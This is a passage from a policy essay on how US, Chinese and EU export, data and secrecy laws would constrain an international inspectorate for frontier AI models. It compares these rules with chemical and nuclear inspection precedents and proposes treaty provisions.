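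The nuclear rules rely more on managed access, which means letting inspectors in while hiding what they don't need to see. Under eCFR's *Scope and conduct of complementary access*, American officials accompany the IAEA team and may remove papers or cover equipment. If that keeps the inspectors from doing their job, the officials must make every reasonable effort to find another way for them to do it. The team may not take away or transmit any document, photograph or sample without the officials' consent.

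Nationality matters less in the U.S. nuclear statute than in export law. The statute bars inspectors who are nationals of countries on the State Department's list of state sponsors of terrorism, which does not include China. It also requires a counterintelligence review at least every five years and forbids giving the IAEA classified information or nuclear-weapon secrets.

Under both systems, consent to an inspection does not cover arms technology. eCFR's *Obtaining consent or warrants to conduct complementary access* specifies that a company that consents to an IAEA visit does not agree to show information controlled under the ITAR, which inspectors need separate government authorization to see. The chemical rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (2013) had the same limit and made the facility responsible for identifying any such technology it knew about. A plant manager can usually do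 that by pointing to a cabinet or a machine, but an AI developer would find it much harder because nobody can list everything a general model might write about weapons.

Copying the rule on research data would also cause trouble, because training methods, test results and experimental checkpoints are research data in the ordinary sense, and they are nearly all an AI inspector would want to see. An AI statute would need to let inspectors see this material by default and protect particular secrets within it.

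### The national security exclusion

Both statutes let the United States keep inspectors away from what it considers most sensitive. Under the chemical law, the President may refuse an inspection of any American facility if the inspection "may pose a threat to the national security interests" of the United States. The Convention gives governments no right to refuse a challenge inspection, so a refusal could be lawful under U.S. law and still break the treaty. The clause has had little testing, since no country asked for a challenge inspection in the Convention's first 25 years.

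The nuclear exclusion is part of the agreement itself. According to the U.S. Code, the United States is a nuclear-weapon state under the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted the Additional Protocol voluntarily, partly to encourage countries without nuclear weapons to do the same. It will not allow inspections of anything with "direct national security significance".

An exclusion like this does little harm in a country known to have nuclear weapons, such as the United States, because inspectors are not there to find out whether it has them. Under an AI treaty, though, the United States and China would be the countries that others most wanted to inspect, and each government would be most likely to call its most capable models vital to national security. If the treaty copied the exclusion word for word, inspectors could be left with access only to models that nobody was worried about.

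The nuclear precedent is good evidence that American law can accommodate foreign inspectors, but it only weakly suggests that an American government would show them its best AI. The chemical precedent is better evidence of that willingness, because the Chemical Weapons Convention binds the United States on the same terms as every other party.

### How a treaty would change the law

A treaty needs the approval of two-thirds of the US Senate, and even then it may not change what a company can lawfully do. American courts apply a treaty directly only if it is "self-executing", meaning it takes effect as domestic law without further legislation. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court refused to enforce an international court's judgment against Texas because the treaties behind it were not self-executing.

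Inspection treaties have therefore come with statutes, presidential orders and departmental rules, which take time. The United States signed the Additional Protocol in June 1998, but Congress did not pass the law to implement it until December 2006, and in February 2008 the President told departments to write their rules. The United States implemented the Chemical Weapons Convention faster. Congress passed a statute in October 1998, and the President issued an order in June 1999, about two years after the Convention took effect.

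Many of these provisions exist to compel companies to accept inspections. No treaty can override the constitutional protection against unreasonable searches, so both statutes provide for warrants. Allowing a willing developer to show its model requires far less. BIS wrote the exception for chemical inspectors as a regulation, and it could write one for AI inspectors before any treaty existed. The State Department could do the same for many items under the ITAR. Only a few subjects, such as nuclear-weapon secrets, would require Congress to act.

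But a later administration could repeal a regulation just as quickly, so a developer or a foreign government would have good reason to prefer a statute. A statute would not be permanent either, since American courts follow a later Act of Congress even over an earlier treaty.

In China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress has to ratify treaties whose terms differ from Chinese statutes, and the terms of an AI inspection treaty almost certainly would. Even after ratification, a developer in Beijing might be unsure what it could legally share. The treaty could replace the usual conditions for sending personal information abroad, but the rules on important data make no similar provision for treaties, and the developer could still need approval under Article 36 of the Data Security Law.

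A Chinese law implementing the treaty could solve this by making approval of a visit also count as approval of any data or technology transfer the visit involved. The two ministries that issue the export catalogue could add an exemption themselves. China has some experience of treaty inspections, since it belongs to the Chemical Weapons Convention and has had an Additional Protocol in force since 2002.

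### What an ordinary licence could do

If BIS required a licence for weights, a developer could apply for one without waiting for any of this. The application could name the agency, the model, the building in Vienna and the tests. BIS normally has to decide an application, or pass it to the President, within 90 days, which is too slow for a one-week test before a release. But a licence usually lasts four years, so it could suit an inspectorate that planned to examine one developer's models repeatedly, if BIS agreed to cover later versions.

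BIS can also attach conditions. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026) describes checks that BIS could require of chip exporters, such as site visits, video inspections and proof of the customer's identity. Similar conditions for weights might require the inspecting agency to keep them on machines with no outside connection and to prove that it had destroyed them after the test. Destruction would be hard to prove because weights, unlike chips, can be copied. Avellar also notes that BIS has a small budget and outdated technology, and that no system exists for accrediting private auditors to do the checks.

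A licence also can't oblige a reluctant developer to admit anyone, and BIS can suspend or revoke it without notice. An American licence has no effect on restrictions under Chinese law, although the 2022 agreement on audit inspections suggests that Chinese regulators can make their own arrangements without a treaty. A licence is probably enough for a single visit by a friendly inspector, but two rivals relying on mutual inspections for their security would need something harder to withdraw.

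### When Brussels requires what Washington restricts

The EU's AI Act can oblige a developer to give access that another country restricts. Article 92, which has applied since 2 August 2026 according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92*, lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate general-purpose models when a developer's documents do not settle whether it has obeyed the Act, or to investigate systemic risks, the Act's term for the large-scale dangers of the most capable models. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the Commission to request access through a programming interface or other technical means, "including source code". Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that developers that refuse face fines. The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

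*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the European Commission to ask for a model's weights, the computers that host it, and the ability to inspect and alter the system's state while it runs. The Commission may ask for every level of access that the developer's own employees have.

An American developer can usually comply today, because its weights and code need no licence for Europe. If BIS listed weights again, or sent another letter like the one in June, the developer could be prosecuted in the US for complying but fined by the EU if it refused. The exception for cooperating governments probably wouldn't help. BIS excludes the EU's aviation safety agency from it because some of the agency's member governments don't count as cooperating. The same reasoning seems to exclude the Commission, even though a French ministry could receive the weights.

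A Chinese developer would have a similar problem sooner, because it would probably need Beijing's approval under Article 36 before opening its files to the Commission.

The Commission may tell a developer to switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do, so that the developer can't learn what they are looking for. This creates a smaller conflict with export controls, because without logs the developer could not tell later whether the model had given a foreign tester an answer containing controlled technology.

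Neither Article 92 nor the July rules excuses a developer from giving access because a foreign law restricts it. The rules do leave some room to negotiate. The access must suit the purpose of the evaluation, and the Commission may extend a deadline if the developer gives good reasons, which could include a pending licence application. "Access to model weights" also need not mean sending a copy to Brussels. Employees normally work with weights on the company's own machines, and the developer could offer evaluators the same arrangement. If that failed, the developer might withdraw the model from Europe, leaving the Commission without an evaluation.

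The July rules also require the Commission's outside experts to protect confidential information and maintain proper security, and the Commission checks whether they have had business with developers. An American developer would also want to know the experts' citizenship, because of the deemed-export rule.

### The case for keeping the bars

The best argument against relaxing these laws is that nobody can recall a stolen copy of a model. The weights of a trillion-parameter model fit on a portable drive the size of a bank card. A spy who learns how a chemical plant works still has to build one, and one who steals a bomb design still needs uranium, but someone who steals weights needs only computers and can then remove the model's safeguards through further training. An inspection meant to make AI safer could therefore give a dangerous model to people who will use it without restraint.

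Inspectors have been involved in spying before. In 1999, American newspapers reported that the United States had used United Nations weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. Inspectorates are also targets of spying. In April 2018, Dutch officers caught four Russian military-intelligence agents beside the headquarters of the chemical weapons inspectorate in The Hague, with equipment in their car for hacking its wireless network. An agency holding the weights of several leading AI models would be a far more valuable target than the one in The Hague.

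The risk of theft also grows with each copy sent to an inspectorate. If each copy had a 1% chance of being stolen, to take an illustrative figure, the chance of at least one theft after 50 copies would be 1 − 0.99^50, or about 40%. Scher and Thiergart list protecting weights against theft among the tasks that governments must start early, since most of the methods they describe need years of research. On this view, the export bars substitute for security measures that do not yet exist.

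The usual legal remedies for stolen secrets help less with AI models than elsewhere. If an international chemical inspector takes an American company's secrets, the company can sue the United States for compensation, and once it has made a basic case, the government has to disprove it. The U.S. Code then imposes sanctions for at least ten years on the inspector and at least five on any government that knowingly induced the leak, although the President can waive the sanctions on governments. These penalties might deter a company or a small state, but a government that believed a stolen model would change the balance of power could decide that the model was worth the penalties.

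Companies have made a version of this argument successfully. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that American drug companies lobbied in the 1990s against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because they feared losing trade secrets. The United States rejected the draft inspection agreement in 2001, and the Convention still has no inspectorate. The paper counts fear of Chinese espionage among the main obstacles to an inspectorate for AI.

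This seems right as an argument against custody, at least until someone can protect a copy from a determined government, but it is much weaker against other kinds of inspection. A tester who queries a model, or who sends a program to an enclave and gets back a score, never holds the weights. Inspectors can also learn a good deal from the hardware. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical inspections of data centres can often substitute for technical methods that are not ready, and inspectors can count chips and install cameras without access to a model. Congress took a similar approach to chemical samples when it required laboratories in the United States to analyse them.

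Supervised viewing falls in between. An inspector can't memorize a trillion weights but can remember how the developer trained the model, which may be more useful than the weights to a rival with plenty of chips. Managed access can reduce this risk by hiding the training code from inspectors who only need to run tests, but it also makes it easier for a developer to hide a violation.

Keeping the bars is also risky, because a government that can't check its rival's models may fear it is behind and cut safety work to catch up. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* that verification could widen the scope for the two countries to cooperate, because each could be more confident that the other was keeping its promises. How far governments should relax the bars therefore depends on what an agreement would achieve. A modest exchange of test results would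 not justify sending weights to inspectors in Vienna, but an enforceable limit on the most dangerous systems might justify considerable risk. Even then, governments would do better to try less intrusive methods first.

### What a treaty and its national laws would need

Political support for an international inspectorate is growing, but not yet in the countries that matter most. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called in September 2026 for mandatory testing of the most advanced AI and a possible international oversight body. Hallas (2026) reports in *Twenty-nation coalition calls for global oversight body on AI* that the United States did not join them. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that governments could limit frontier AI development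 in ways that outsiders can verify and audit.

The most detailed draft text is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). It would create an agency to check compliance, alongside separate verification efforts by the United States and China. Its confidentiality clause resembles those of older treaties and would oblige the agency to "take every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets". Staff who leaked secrets would face criminal penalties. The draft also protects whistleblowers, offers them asylum, and forbids countries from interfering with each other's satellites and other remote monitoring. Whistleblowing and remote monitoring don't require a developer to export anything, although a whistleblower who brought documents along might well break export or secrecy law.

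Most of the missing provisions concern the laws that would otherwise stop the agency's inspectors at the door. A treaty would need at least the following:

1. A list of what inspectors may query, view or copy. Weights should normally stay in the developer's country, and custody should need separate consent from that country's government.
2. A promise by each government that access under the treaty is lawful under its export, data and secrecy rules, with one named office to give any remaining approvals by a fixed deadline.
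3. A right to object to individual inspectors, with some limit so that a government can't reject every national of a rival country.
4. Managed access, with a duty to offer another way of answering the inspectors' question whenever officials hide something.
5. A national security exclusion narrow enough that it can't cover a developer's most capable general models. It might protect a version trained on military records, for example, but not the model from which the developer made it.
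6. Challenge inspections at short notice. The Chemical Weapons Convention combines these with monitoring from a distance, a precedent that the 2025 draft cites.
7. Criminal penalties for leaks, and a rule on which country prosecutes, since the agency's staff would otherwise probably have immunity.

Countries would also need national laws to carry out the treaty. In the United States, BIS could copy the exception for chemical inspectors and extend it to source code and weights, and the State Department could write a matching one for arms technology. Congress would need to provide for warrants and for compensation if an inspector stole a model. It would also have to keep what officials learned out of public records, as it did for business secrets from chemical inspections (GovInfo). It should also stop BIS from cancelling inspectors' access by letter, or at least require notice to the agency.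 Otherwise an order like the one in June could end an inspection that the treaty guaranteed.

China would need a treaty clause for important data, an approval procedure under Article 36, and an automatic licence for inspections under the export catalogue. It would also have to decide what happens if an inspector comes across core data or a state secret, because the developer's staff could currently be punished for a disclosure they didn't know they were making. The EU could agree to accept the agency's findings where they covered the information the AI Office needed, so that a developer would not have to give the same weights to two inspectorates.

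Governments may take a long time to agree on all this. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* notes that the IAEA took thirteen years after its founding to settle its model inspection agreement. The paper suggests using access to American chips as an incentive to join. This would give China a reason to accept inspectors, but it would also require Washington to relax the chip controls it regards as its main advantage over China.
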